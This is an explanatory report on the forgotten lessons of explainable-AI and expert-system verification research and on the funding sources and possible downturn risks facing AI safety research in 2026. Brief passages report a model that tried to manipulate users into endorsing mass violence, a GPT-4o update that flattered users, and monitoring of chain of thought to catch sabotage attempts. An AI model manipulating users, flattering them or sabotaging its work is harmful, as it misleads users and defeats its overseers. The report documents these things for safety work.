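DARPA announced a research programme on explainable AI in 2016 and launched it in May 2017. The programme focused on neural networks and other programs that learn from data, which have no written rules to translate. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe eleven teams that built explainable systems and a twelfth that studied the psychology of explanation.

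The twelfth team reviewed the earlier research for the others. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) describe an "Explainability Winter" from the early 1990s to the early 2010s. They found that the newer systems, like those of the 1970s and early 1980s, mostly tried to expose a program's inner workings. Swartout and Johanna Moore had already called this approach the "recap as explanation" myth in 1988.

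A heat map, which marks the parts of an image that most affected a neural network's decision, has the same weakness. If it highlights one corner of a chest X-ray, a doctor learns where the evidence was but not why it should indicate pneumonia. The map might be more useful to a developer, who could notice that the corner contains only the hospital's label. Mueller and colleagues suggest that many of the early explanation systems also helped developers more than their intended users.

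Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) are more critical in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*. They write that researchers typically started with an untested idea of a good explanation, built an algorithm around it and never showed that it helped anyone. They say this work "often ignored" more than 40 years of research. Clancey co-wrote both reviews, so neither is neutral about the value of the older work.

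Other evidence partly supports them. Gunning and Aha mention in a parenthesis that summarising a system's inner workings is not enough, but they give no source, and nothing in their reference list is older than 2015. The programme's leaders evidently knew the lesson, but a reader could not have traced it to Swartout or Clancey. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) likewise remarks that the problem "seems to be rediscovered today". The old papers were still available, however. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes both MYCIN and NEOMYCIN, and warns that NEOMYCIN's explanations may contain too much detail for users.

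DARPA also paid for the 2019 review, so it did not ignore the past. But the review's first version appeared in February 2018, nine months after the programme began, when the other teams had already started work.

The programme did require explanations to be tested with people. Its plan was to compare users who received full explanations with users who received partial ones or none. One team had people play a version of the video game StarCraft II with an AI helper, before and after seeing explanations of its behaviour. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports that participants began with "impressively wrong" ideas about the helper, and that those who understood it better worked with it better.

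Outside the programme, testing was often weaker. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) examined 97 papers that had tested explanations on people and found hardly any use of cognitive or social science. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) notes that many studies relied on users' own ratings of satisfaction, trust and confidence. Such ratings can be badly misleading. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used a chess-teaching program to show that most explanations increase satisfaction, even when they are poor or incorrect.

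The older research had not settled how to explain a decision either. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alam in which written reasons did not make users of a simulated diagnosis system more satisfied. Satisfaction is a poor measure, but the result is still a reason not to assume that XPLAIN's explanations would have worked in a clinic. Physicians also had other reasons to avoid MYCIN, since the wards had no computer terminals and a consultation took 20 minutes.

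### The people who moved on

Researchers who had worked on earlier systems brought much of the older knowledge back to the field. Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975, later wrote a book about how scientists work with rovers on Mars, and then worked with DARPA's psychology team. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists ten papers and two presentations from his work with that team.

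Some knowledge had also stayed in use in a neighbouring field. Researchers on tutoring programs kept studying how to explain things to a particular learner, and they had better evidence of success. Mueller and colleagues describe a 1995 test in which apprentice technicians trained for about 25 hours with SHERLOCK, a program that taught them to find faults in electronic circuits, and then outperformed technicians with ten or more years of experience. Two members of DARPA's psychology team drew on this research in *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Clancey and Hoffman, 2021) to argue that explainable-AI researchers could adopt methods from tutoring.

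Research on checking expert systems had far fewer successors. In *Incremental Lifecycle Validation Of Knowledge-based Systems Through Commonkads*, Batarseh (2011) developed a new way to choose test cases as a doctoral student at the University of Central Florida. Avelino Gonzalez supervised the work and Rainer Knauf sat on the committee. Both had kept the FLAIRS track going. Batarseh later moved on to other kinds of AI.

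### The fault records nobody kept

The checking tools are hard to reuse. Lockheed stopped developing EVA when its Prolog version proved difficult to move to other computers, and Ginsberg's KB-Reducer ran on a Lisp workstation, a type of machine that manufacturers no longer make. Anyone who wanted to test the tools now would probably have to rebuild them from published descriptions. In *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, Preece wanted standard versions of each method because the checkers that researchers had evaluated all had different capabilities.

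Records of real faults were even scarcer. Preece attributes this partly to developers' reluctance to advertise their failures. So researchers often tested their tools on faults they had invented and planted.

Whether such measurements apply to real systems depends on which faults people make. Suppose a checker finds 80 percent of conflicts between rules but only 10 percent of wrong numbers. If a researcher plants equal numbers of each, the checker finds 45 percent of the faults. If only one real fault in ten is a conflict and the rest are wrong numbers, it finds 17 percent. Without records of real faults, nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth. Preece thought software engineers knew hardly more about their own methods, so the gap was not unique to AI.

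AI developers have disclosed more in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company published an account of the mistake. The update had done well in tests before release, and some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery. That September, Anthropic explained how three infrastructure bugs had made some of Claude's answers worse for several weeks without its evaluations detecting the problem.

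These accounts describe both the fault and how it got past testing, which is the information Preece lacked. In both cases, however, users had already complained in public. An expert system used inside one company had no public users to complain about its bad advice, so its owner could keep quiet. More accounts appeared in 2026, but developers still choose most of what they publish, so the published cases can't show how common each kind of fault is.

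Compulsory reporting fills only part of this gap. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The law covers only severe incidents, but people designing checking tools also need to know about ordinary mistakes.

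### Which losses were costly

Many of the forgotten results had little further use. Methods for comparing rules don't help with neural networks, which have no rules to compare, and the researchers who later verified neural networks needed different mathematics. XPLAIN's method has a similar limit: it could justify the Digitalis Advisor because a program had generated the Advisor from stated facts and principles, but a neural network gets its weights from training.

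Other results were easy to find again. Mueller and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers had "repeatedly discovered" the same desirable features of an explanation, such as suiting the user's goals and knowledge. MYCIN could answer questions about why it had not reached some other conclusion, and in 2017 Tim Miller argued that every "why" question implies a comparison with an alternative. If several groups can reach an idea independently, they each lose only a little time when it is forgotten.

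Researchers could also easily rediscover that a trace is inadequate, since Gunning and Aha needed only a parenthesis to say so. Acting on it is harder, because researchers have to recruit people, give them a realistic task and measure whether the explanation improves their decisions. A satisfaction survey takes much less work. Reading Swartout would not have made the fuller test any easier, so forgotten papers probably explain only part of the weak testing.

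The missing fault records are a more serious loss, because nobody can work out by reasoning what went wrong in systems that companies switched off in the 1990s. Much of this information was never collected, and it no longer can be. It would still help banks and insurers that run on business rules, since they need to know what share of real mistakes a check for overlaps and gaps is likely to catch.

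The reasons behind individual rules are also hard to recover once the specialists have left. A programmer who inherits the tetracycline rule can read the age limit of 7 but can't tell whether it is a medical threshold or a rough guess, or when a doctor might reasonably ignore it. Medical textbooks can answer those questions, but no textbook explains why a company's engineers added a particular exception to a rule about its own discontinued products.

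The main harm from losing people was delay. The bibliography of the 2019 review runs to about 60 pages, and somebody had to assemble it before the other DARPA teams could use it. Clancey could help because he was still working 42 years after joining the MYCIN project. If the revival had come ten or fifteen years later, the team might have had only the papers to work from.

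## Who pays for AI safety research in 2026, and what a downturn would cut

The big European projects on checking expert systems ended in the 1990s, and few other funders replaced their money. AI safety research (work on making AI systems behave as intended and on limiting the harm when they don't) has more funders in 2026 and far more money. But much of that money comes from AI companies or from people who own shares in them, so a fall in AI share prices could reduce funding from several sources at once.

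### Three kinds of downturn

People use "AI winter" for events that would affect safety research differently:

- Market fall: investors withdraw money while AI keeps improving.
- Technical stall: AI itself stops improving much.
- Loss of support: money keeps flowing into AI, but companies, donors or governments spend less on safety.

AI capability was rising fast in late 2026, so a market fall and a loss of support are more likely in the near term than a technical stall. They are also more worrying, because safety researchers would have less money while the systems they study became more powerful. A stall would give researchers more time to study those systems, although it would probably also cause a market fall, since investors have paid for growth.

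Revenue can level off even while the technology improves. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's internal target. Two months is too short to establish a trend.

### What the companies and donors spend

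AI companies' own safety teams are probably the largest source of safety research, but the companies don't publish comparable budgets. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic spent 1 percent of its operating expenses on safety research, that would be $700 million a year at that rate.

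That would be more than the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025. The figures for those funders come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant-making platform Manifund updated on 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna |
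| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | a Swiss nonprofit that also invests |
| Astralis Foundation | not known | $100m | more than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
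| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | several donors |
| Five smaller funders | $17m | $53m | various |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of the figures are estimates, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another, but double counting can't easily explain a threefold increase.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, accounts for about 72 percent of the 2025 total and 54 percent of the 2026 total. But its $1 billion for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, including biological ones. The AI grants it had listed or announced by November come to about $480 million. Counting only those grants reduces its 2026 share to a little over a third, with two months of grants still to come.

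The field therefore seems to depend less on one funder than it did in 2025, though part of that change relies on money that has not yet appeared. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them.

SFF's growth also comes largely from Coefficient's main donor, Moskovitz, although SFF has a separate row in the table. In SFF's main round for 2026, Tallinn provided $34.1 million, about what SFF gave in all of 2025. Moskovitz provided another $29 million, which accounts for nearly all of the increase.

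A research group with many supporters can still rely on a few people for its money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the nonprofit's main supporters in 2025 as Coefficient Giving, the AI Safety Fund, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). But Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, provided the $55 million that started CSET in 2019, and the AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

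### Governments and universities

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and funds research, grew out of a taskforce that the government started in 2023 with £100 million. Congress gave the American equivalent $10 million for 2024. Public funding like this changes more slowly after a market fall than a company's budget does.

Some British public programmes also rely on the companies. The institute's Alignment Project is a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Manifund reports that in October 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, promised $250 million worth of computing over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

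University researchers often work on short grants from the same governments and foundations. DARPA, for example, now runs the AI Forge programme with the National Science Foundation. The programme's current awards are about $1.5 million for one year, so a change of policy could end a project quickly. Schmidt Sciences gave slightly over $10 million to 27 projects in 2025, an average of about $370,000 each.

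Schmidt Sciences issued three more calls for proposals on AI safety in 2026. It was due to choose winners for two of them by the end of the summer but had announced no winners by 1 November. The delay may have more to do with staff than with money, because the head of the programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July.

Universities have another, less direct link to AI finance through their endowments. The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against corporate concentration, says in *Brace For Impact* that financiers are repackaging risky data-centre debt and selling it to pension funds and university endowments. Wilkins (2026) summarises the report in *New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow* but doesn't say how much of this debt the endowments hold. A university that lost money this way might hire fewer people in every subject, including AI safety.

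### Evaluators who need permission

Outside evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour. They need money, which can come from donors, and early access to the models, which only the developers can give. METR, an American evaluator, takes no payment from companies for its evaluations. Even so, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 before METR could publish it.

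A downturn is more likely to shorten evaluators' deadlines than to end this access, since letting an evaluator use a model costs a company little. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, after allowing several months for GPT-4. OpenAI was growing rapidly at the time, and a company that was short of cash and behind its rivals would have at least as much reason to hurry.

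### Why several sources would fall together

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic. Tallinn funds SFF, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors to Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, fund Schmidt Sciences. These three organisations and Macroscopic gave about 85 percent of the 2025 total in the table.

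It is unclear how much of Anthropic each investor still owns, and none depends on it entirely. Moskovitz, for instance, made his fortune mainly from Facebook. But Facebook's owner, Meta, is also spending heavily on AI, so its shares offer only limited protection against a fall in the AI market.

The OpenAI Foundation is more exposed because its wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. Anthropic's staff could become an even larger source of donations, and the company's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. On its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, the stock market valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion, according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026). Gifts worth 1 percent of the company would be $13 billion, seven times the 2026 total in the table. Not all of it would go to AI safety, and staff at newly listed companies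 usually have to wait months to sell their shares. If the shares fell far enough in the meantime, much of this money would never arrive.

Some funders have rules to keep their decisions independent of AI companies. When Coefficient Giving invests in an AI company, it normally donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. These rules don't protect either funder's budget from a downturn, since their donors may hold AI shares through ordinary investments.

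Donors can, however, choose how quickly to react. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion and gives away $500 million a year. If its assets halve, it can halve its grants, or keep giving $500 million a year for ten more years even if its investments earn nothing. An AI company that is losing money has less freedom to delay cuts.

Existing grants would also delay the cuts, as they did after the expert-system market crashed. In 2025 Coefficient promised $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety. The cuts would probably affect new applicants first. By November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 small grants totaling $9.15 million, many of them to people starting projects or changing careers. Cutting such grants would save donors very little but could keep many people from entering the field.

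### The evidence for a market fall

Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues argue in *The AI boom*, an August 2026 post on the European Central Bank's blog, that AI share prices are likely to fall even if the technology succeeds and investors behave rationally. At first, a new technology is used on a small scale, and investors can offset its risk by holding other assets. Once the whole economy depends on it, its failure would damage those assets too, so investors demand a higher return for holding the shares, which lowers their price.

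If a company earns $5 a share every year and investors want a return of 5 percent, they will pay $100 for a share. If the technology then spreads and earnings rise to $6, but investors want 8 percent, they will pay only $75, although the company is earning more.

Andersson and colleagues also give the more familiar explanation that overconfident investors pay too much. They stress that nobody can predict the timing, and that prices could still be much higher in future, even after a correction. They do not speak for the bank, but in November its vice-president, Boris Vujcic, gave a similar warning about sudden losses, which The Brussels Times reported in *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors* (2026).

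By then prices were already falling. Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia's shares lost 47.5 percent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 17.9 percent, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). Another sharp drop followed on 4 December.

NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) attributes the fall to higher interest rates, turmoil in Nvidia's leadership and election victories by Democrats who want stricter regulation and fewer data centres. None of these is a failure of the technology. NPR also reports that Nvidia invests in AI companies and lends them money, which they use to buy its chips. If one of these companies got into trouble, it could hurt its lenders and suppliers, and therefore the donors who own shares in them.

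However, there is good evidence that investors are starting to distinguish between strong and weak AI companies, as Mathis (2026) described in October in *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* If that continues, donors who own different AI companies may not all lose money together. On 19 November, in the middle of the decline, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares lost more than 8 percent the next day, when the whole market fell, but on 25 November they rose while shares in companies that build AI infrastructure fell, according to Deutscher's *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (2026).

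Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November also contains both good and bad news. Nolan gives the figures:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6bn | $17bn |
| Growth over the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
| Operating result | $974m profit | $567m loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Revenue had been $1.4 billion a year earlier, so even the slower growth was very fast. The company blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought at high short-term prices. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

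The spending commitments are more of a concern. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the share sale. The commitments will be easy to meet if revenue keeps growing quickly. If it doesn't, managers would have to find savings outside these contracts, which the company can't easily cancel, and research that brings in no revenue would be an obvious place to look.

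### The collapse of FTX

Safety research lost a major donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. In February 2022, its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his colleagues had launched the FTX Future Fund to reduce long-term dangers to humanity, including those from AI. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million across AI and several other subjects. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

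It is unclear how much of the $160 million went unpaid. Some recipients also lost money they had already received, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover recent gifts for its creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several related projects, agreed to repay $26.8 million. The Alignment Research Center, a small safety group, said it would return a $1.25 million grant.

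Anthropic fared much better because it kept the $500 million that FTX had invested in it. A bankrupt investor can sell its shares but has no claim on the money it paid for them, so FTX's administrators sold the stake to other investors in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

Other donors responded within weeks but did not replace all the lost funding. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants. It also paused most new commitments in its programmes on long-term risks until the end of January 2023, then raised its standard for grants. Its main donor had also become poorer, because Meta's shares lost about 64 percent of their value in 2022. SFF offered faster grants from December, but its total for 2023 was $33 million, about a fifth of what the Future Fund had committed. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many individual researchers, still reported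 an unusual shortage of money.

The field recovered in favourable conditions. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and the boom that followed brought in new donors and led the British government to fund its taskforce. FTX's losses also came from cryptocurrency, so they did not directly affect people whose wealth was in AI. A fall in AI shares would be harder to recover from, because many of the donors who might fill the gap would also be losing money.

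### Cuts during the boom

Safety teams have also lost support while AI money was plentiful. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Former staff told *Fortune* that the team had never received the promised computing power.

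OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Some members of each team moved to other jobs in the company, so it's unclear how much safety work stopped. Still, the closures show that a public promise does little to protect a research team without its own budget.

Governments changed course for political and financial reasons. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and gave it more responsibility for national security and competitiveness. The center is now working on AI Forge. The administration also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress preserved most of the funding.

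In August 2024 a new British government cancelled £1.3 billion of planned spending on computing, including £500 million for a national AI research facility, saying its predecessor had never set the money aside. In June 2025 it revived the largest part of the plan, a supercomputer in Edinburgh, with up to £750 million.

Philanthropic funding grew overall in 2026, but some programs closed or scaled back. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August and was replaced by a smaller fund. Its managers partly blamed institutional difficulties with grants to individuals, companies and policy work. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, one of FAR.AI's five main supporters, appeared to be winding down, and the Future of Life Institute paused its fellowships for doctoral students.

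Political controversy held up other grants. According to Manifund, SFF's organisers admitted in September that their 2026 round had caused confusion and delays, and that some applicants its evaluators had recommended received nothing from it. They also said they did not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. That could make fundraising harder for some campaigning groups, even in a year when SFF gave more than ever.

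## Ways to keep a safety research agenda alive, judged against the record

A research agenda is a set of questions and methods for answering them. It can outlive the people who began it, as the search for gaps in decision tables did. An organisation can also continue after its agenda ends. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked mainly on technical safety research from 2000 until about 2022, then turned to warning the public and policymakers about AI (MIRI, 2025). Lack of money doesn't seem to have forced the change, since MIRI ran no fundraiser between 2019 and late 2025. A group preparing for a downturn has to decide whether it wants to save its agenda, the organisation or both.

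### Writing methods into standards and purchasing rules

If a standard requires a check, manufacturers have to pay for it on every product, whatever research funders think of the subject. A purchasing rule has the same effect because the buyer refuses to pay until the supplier provides the evidence. The safety bag has lasted since the 1980s with the help of the standard IEC 61508. The closest case to a purchasing rule is in shipping, where owners demanded certification.

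Voluntary official guidance is much weaker. American agencies published a handbook and eight volumes of guidelines on checking expert systems, and both have largely fallen out of use. A legal duty can also fail if the enforcer has too few staff. Founders Pledge, which directs entrepreneurs' donations, reports that the European Union's AI Office has a mandate to enforce safety standards on manipulation by AI but lacks the capacity. Nonprofits are helping. FAR.AI, for example, is developing evaluations for the office with a $500,000 grant. But enforcement that relies on donations could stop in a downturn, which the rule was meant to withstand.

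The main drawback of writing a standard is that it takes years of experts' time. Part of the document that will turn ISO/IEC's 2024 report into requirements was still a draft in April 2026. A group that begins this work when its funding falls will probably finish too late. If no manufacturer has delayed or changed a product because of a clause within two or three years of its publication, that is a sign the clause has failed.

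### Moving the work into a body that runs or licenses AI

An agency that flies aircraft or licenses reactors needs answers about particular systems, so it has a reason to keep funding research when fashions change. When NASA retired its F-15, it moved the work on learning flight controllers to another aircraft. Working inside an agency also gives researchers access to code and engineers, but they gain real influence only if managers need their approval before a launch. Two years before Remote Agent flew, NASA's model-checking group had found the kind of error that later made it fail, but nobody had assigned the group to check the rest of the program.

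Governments have recently set up many new bodies to test AI. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a data set of 323 events in the field's history, lists no itemised grants for evaluations before 2024, and grants worth about $96.7 million since. More than half of that money funds the Canadian and Australian safety institutes. Neither institute licenses AI, so a government could close one without delaying anyone's product.

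A government can also keep an institute but change what it studies. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* links the new name to a shift towards cyberattacks by AI. The shift probably helped researchers who study hacking more than it helped their colleagues.

Researchers who join such a body give up some freedom to choose their questions and publish the answers. They should worry if managers release systems without waiting for their findings, or fill research posts only with temporary staff.

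### Stating requirements without naming a technology

Safety requirements that describe a system's behavior, rather than its internal design, can still apply when the technology changes. The requirement that no two rules conflict applies only to systems that have rules, but any system that controls a railway must never send two trains onto the same track. In the Austrian interlocking, an expert system enforced requirements of this second kind on conventional software. Engineers now use simple monitors to enforce them on neural networks, so the approach has already survived one such change.

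The same choice arises with chain of thought, the text a language model writes while it works through a problem. In July 2025 researchers from several AI companies and the British institute jointly argued for protecting developers' ability to monitor it. If models stopped reasoning in readable text, a rule that developers must read the chain of thought would lose its purpose. They could still be held to a rule that they must catch 95 percent of sabotage attempts in a set test, though they would need another way to meet it.

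General wording isn't enough to keep a safety research agenda alive. Batarseh and colleagues observe that most assurance methods for expert systems aimed at general solutions, and this did not keep the field together. Someone still has to invent a test for each new technology, which takes the most effort. General documents can also contain hidden assumptions, as Ladkin found when ISO/IEC's report didn't fit a controller that learns in flight. A requirement is too vague to be useful if two competent assessors can apply it to the same system and reach opposite verdicts.

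### Building tools on software that others maintain

A research tool usually stops working some time after its author stops updating it. If it runs on widely used software, other people at least maintain that software. KB-Reducer depended on Lisp workstations, which disappeared, and any checker written for the leading commercial expert-system shells would eventually have lost its platform too. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) follows the four most prominent companies that sold these shells. Two were bought in 1998 and 1999, one closed between 2007 and 2010, and the last sold its assets in 2019.

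EVA shows the risk of applying this advice too simply. Its team relied on other people's software, the Prolog language, and that made EVA hard to move to other computers. Lisp was the standard language of AI research until, as Senator describes, languages such as C++ and Java replaced it.

Popularity among AI researchers is therefore a poor guide to whether software will last. It is better to ask who would maintain it if AI research shrank. Many current safety tools run on PyTorch, a free library for building neural networks. It has a great many users, but most of them work in AI.

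A method is most likely to survive once it becomes part of an ordinary product, as rule processing did in Oracle's databases. More recently, AI companies adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers on this and related techniques in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time reinforcement learning from human feedback had become a standard way to train commercial models. But the inventors lose control of how their method is used, because each company decides what behaviour to reward.

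Portable tools take longer to write and fit any one system less well. An easy test of portability is to ask a newcomer to install the tool on a current computer without the author's help. If installation takes more than a day or two, the tool is unlikely to outlast its author's grant.

### Publishing faults and test sets

A published test set needs hardly any staff, so it can survive years without funding. Toosi and colleagues count public data sets among the useful results of the second winter, when disappointed researchers had become more careful about evidence. They name 15, including the MNIST digits and a collection of spam emails.

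Publishing a fault can also get it fixed. According to Founders Pledge, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused the same request when someone made it directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

Good evidence doesn't always protect the people who collect it, since ALPAC's measurements helped end funding for machine translation. Bad data can also mislead a whole field. Toosi and colleagues cite a review of more than 400 studies that used machine learning to detect or predict COVID-19 from chest scans. The reviewers found none fit for clinical use, partly because of poor-quality data.

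Storage is cheap. The larger burdens are legal advice, embarrassment, the risk of helping attackers, and the need to keep writing new questions to replace those that leak into training data. A collection is failing when nobody has added a real fault for a year, or when every system scores close to the maximum.

### Holding reserves

If a group spends $10 million a year and gets $6 million of it from one funder, a 70 percent cut by that funder would leave the group $4.2 million short each year. A reserve of $15 million would cover the gap for about three and a half years. Covering it through a six-year winter, roughly the length of the second one, would take $25.2 million.

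The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table ignores interest and inflation.

| What happens | Yearly gap | How long $15m lasts | Reserve needed for six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main funder cuts 70% | $4.2m | 3.6 years | $25.2m |
| Main funder cuts 40% | $2.4m | 6.3 years | $14.4m |
| Main funder stops giving | $6m | 2.5 years | $36m |
| Main funder cuts 70%, the others cut 30% | $5.4m | 2.8 years | $32.4m |
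| Main funder cuts 70%, the group spends 20% less | $2.2m | 6.8 years | $13.2m |

Cutting spending by a fifth makes the reserve last nearly twice as long, because the $2 million saved reduces the shortfall from $4.2 million to $2.2 million. Early, moderate cuts therefore extend the reserve by more than their size suggests.

A 70 percent cut is severe but possible. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Deconstructing the Not-So-Great Nonprofit Recession* reports that contributions to five large donor-advised funds (accounts from which people later give to charities) fell by 20 to 54 percent from 2007 to 2008. Grants from those funds to charities may have fallen less. FTX's giving, however, stopped completely.

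Safety groups vary in how much money they aim to keep in reserve. MIRI aims for two years' spending, which would last about 4.8 years in the first case in the table. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) aims for twelve months' spending, which would last 2.4 years in the same case. According to its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought has enough money to last until mid-December 2026 and is asking donors for enough to continue until June 2027.

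*Do Operating Reserves Stabilize Spending by Nonprofit Organizations?* (Calabrese, 2018) used American data from 1995 to 2011 to examine whether reserves work. The commonly advised reserve of up to six months' expenses is too small to replace all lost income, but may be enough to buy time to find another solution. Calabrese's earlier study, *Running on Empty*, found that organisations with concentrated public funding tended to hold smaller reserves, although they have more reason to save.

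Funders can correct this by paying for reserves directly. Kendeda Fund's *Operating Reserves for Organizational Resilience* describes a programme that did so and cites a recommended minimum of three months' expenses. In the example, a reserve of that size would last seven months.

MIRI's experience shows how hard it is to rebuild reserves. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI's first appeal in six years had raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. MIRI thinks a fall in cryptocurrency prices may have reduced some supporters' giving. The appeal and two later gifts roughly tripled its reserves, but $10 million of the $16.3 million in new money came from Dustin Moskovitz, who already supplies much of the field's funding. A reserve from one donor still protects a group if that donor later stops giving, but it isn't evidence that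 anyone else would refill it.

A reserve also has to keep its value when AI shares fall. Benjamin Todd warned in *AI stocks could crash* (2024) that many safety donors' wealth moves with those shares. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* argues that donors would have least to give when AI was going badly and the need was greatest. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement many of these donors belong to.) The post also gives the opposing view that AI shares would most likely fall because AI had proved less powerful than expected, which would leave less to fix. That is reassuring if AI progress stalls, but not if the market falls while AI keeps improving. In either case, the group should keep its reserve in cash or bonds.

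There is a serious case for spending the money instead. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that a dollar can achieve things in 2026 that it cannot in 2028, because politicians are forming their positions on AI and talented people are choosing careers. The $15 million in the example would pay for all of the group's work for eighteen months. The case for spending now is strongest for campaigns with a deadline, and much weaker for a long experiment that would be worthless if the group had to abandon it halfway.

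An endowment avoids the time limit because the group spends only the investment income. At 4 percent a year, covering a gap of $4.2 million would take an endowment of $105 million, and covering the whole budget would take $250 million. Even well-established institutes usually need other income. The Whitehead Institute's *Financial Summary* (2025) shows that this biomedical research centre got 22 percent of its revenue and support from investments ($28.3 million of $128.4 million). Producing that much at a 4 percent payout would take an endowment of about $700 million.

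For either kind of saving, the early warning sign is a budget that grows faster than the reserve. If a group holds the same $15 million for years while its spending doubles, the money will last half as long.

### Protecting training posts and careers

Even a short gap in funding can end careers. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) looks at American biomedical labs whose main federal grants expired and were later renewed, and compares labs that waited more than 30 days for the new money with labs that received it on time.

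In labs with only one such grant, a funding gap raised the chance that a team member would no longer be working in the United States by 3 percentage points, a relative increase of about 40 percent. For graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, the increase was 6.1 points. The study found no such effect on faculty. Gaps longer than 90 days had no greater effect than shorter ones, so people seem to leave quickly. All these labs eventually got their money, which makes the losses look especially wasteful.

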